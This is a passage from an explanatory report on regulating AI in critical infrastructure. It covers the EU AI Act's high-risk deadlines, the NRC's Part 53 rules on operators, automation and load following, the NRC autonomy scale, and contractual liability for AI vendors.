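| AI system | When the high-risk rules apply |
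|---|---|
| Safety component in running a designated water, gas, heating or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | By 2 August 2028, through the EU's separate machinery law |
| Infrastructure AI already in use before 2 December 2027 | After a significant change to its design, or by 2 August 2030 if a public authority uses it |

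The original date for infrastructure was 2 August 2026. The EU postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Under the exemption for existing systems, a vendor that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It is unclear from the preamble whether retraining the AI counts as a significant change. If it does, owners may put off useful updates to keep the exemption; otherwise, the AI's behaviour could change several times without a new assessment.

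The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), so the Commission's examples may still change.

### Licensed operators at US nuclear plants

Nuclear law assigns responsibility to named, licensed people. In 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every nuclear power unit to have a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* recounts this history. Installing an AI adviser at such a plant does not by itself allow the owner to reduce the crew.

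A new set of rules, Part 53, gives developers of new reactors an alternative. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Part 53 divides plants into "interaction-dependent" ones, which need individually licensed operators, and "self-reliant" ones, whose staff can hold a general licence instead. A self-reliant plant must meet its safety criteria without counting on human action to limit an accident, as Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains.

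Both classes still need people. *§ 53.730 Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel* (2026), in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires operators to be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location". At a self-reliant plant, they must also monitor the reactor continually, receive its data and be able to send out maintenance staff promptly. The wording appears to allow the remote centres that microreactor developers want, perhaps with one person watching several reactors, but the NRC must approve each staffing plan.

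This arrangement matches responsibility to control better than approval under time pressure does. The developer must prove beforehand that the plant will be safe even if the operator does nothing, so nobody can later blame the operator for failing to save it. Part 53 also addresses the misleading light at Three Mile Island by requiring direct indications of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed.

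The most important provision for automation concerns load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output to match demand. The eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* (2026) allows load following if an operator, an automated control system or a protection system with extra-cautious limits can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. A person therefore does not have to approve each change. If an AI at a grid company sent the demands, this arrangement would be bounded autonomy.

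It is less clear whether an AI could move the control rods itself. Part 53 forbids the owner from letting "anyone" without a licence manipulate the controls. "Anyone" normally refers to people, and reactors have long had automatic controls. The eCFR's *§ 53.725 General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026) defines automation as any device or system that fully or partly accomplishes a task, which covers both a simple relay and a neural network. Developers must explain which safety functions they assign to people, automation and the plant's physical properties, and the NRC can examine an AI's role at that stage.

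Part 53 still reserves one kind of decision for people. In an emergency, the owner may break a licence condition if nothing else would protect the public, but a licensed operator must approve it first. The rule therefore requires human judgement most strictly in emergencies, including the unfamiliar ones that supporters of autonomous operation want AI to handle.

### Does nuclear AI need its own rules?

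The NRC's strategic plan for AI from 2023 includes a rough scale of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The plant uses no AI | None |
| 1 | Offers insight that does not affect safety or control | Advisory AI |
| 2 | Makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, which a person vets and carries out | Advisory AI |
| 3 | Decides and acts under human oversight | Bounded autonomy |
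| 4 | Runs without relying on human intervention | Autonomous operation |

The scale helps the NRC prepare for future applications but does not authorise any of them. It measures only how much people are involved, so an AI that can move one valve slightly and an AI that runs a whole reactor would both be at level 3 if a person oversaw them.

The NRC published a paper on AI principles with the Canadian and British nuclear regulators on 5 September 2024, according to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper encourages beneficial uses of AI and discusses the challenges they raise, but its guidance is not binding. The NRC's website now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of 29 September 2026, with no change in meaning.

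In *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece in Fierce Network, communications analyst Stephen Saunders accuses the NRC of claiming that its existing rules are enough while admitting that none were written for AI.

The NRC replies that its rules already cover any change to a plant. In Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, NRC spokesperson Christine Saah Nazer says a plant operator that wants to use AI for a safety-related task can either ask the NRC for approval or document why the AI would have no more than a minimal effect on the events in the plant's safety analysis.

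A study for the NRC, published in October 2024, gives each side some support. It examined more than 500 regulatory guides and found possible gaps in 71. Nuclear Engineering International reports that most of the regulations require an action without specifying that a person must do it, so an AI could often comply. But the study found too little guidance on how to evaluate an AI's calculations. It also left open whether AI systems need switches for handing control to operators, and whether operators should still train on tasks the AI has taken over.

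Nuclear AI is therefore regulated, but the rules give inspectors little help in judging a learned model. That matters most when a plant documents for itself that an AI would have a minimal effect, because someone has to check the reasoning. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), the NRC expects recent changes to cut the hours its staff spend on direct baseline inspections by 38%. The agency says the changes focus inspectors on the most important risks. In a later article for Fierce Network, Saunders welcomes the NRC's new research on testing AI but warns that a proposed cut of nearly 200 jobs would weaken it.

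### What the laws permit and who pays

| Law | What it requires in practice | Positions it permits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 833 (not enacted) | State agencies watch the AI live and approve each action, or review its actions periodically | Advisory AI; AI that acts alone only under the exception |
| Montana's act | The owner writes a risk-management policy after the AI starts work | All three |
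| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Testing, records and people who can override and stop the AI | Advisory AI and bounded autonomy; autonomous operation if oversight remains effective |
| US rules for existing nuclear plants | A minimum licensed crew, and approval or a documented assessment for safety-related AI | Advisory AI, and bounded autonomy where the safety assessment supports it |
| Part 53, for self-reliant nuclear plants | Proof that safety needs no human action, and a licensed person who monitors the reactor and can shut it down | Advisory AI and bounded autonomy; nearly autonomous operation under a person's watch |

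Who would compensate the burned technician depends on other laws, such as those on product liability and workers' compensation, and on the contract between the plant's owner and the vendor.

A contract that limits the vendor's liability can weaken its reasons to be careful. Suppose the limit is $200,000 and a serious accident would cost $100 million. Extra testing for $500,000 would lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The testing is worthwhile overall because it would reduce expected accident costs by $1 million, but the vendor's expected saving would be only $2,000. An owner who accepts such a limit should therefore require the testing in the contract or pay for it directly.
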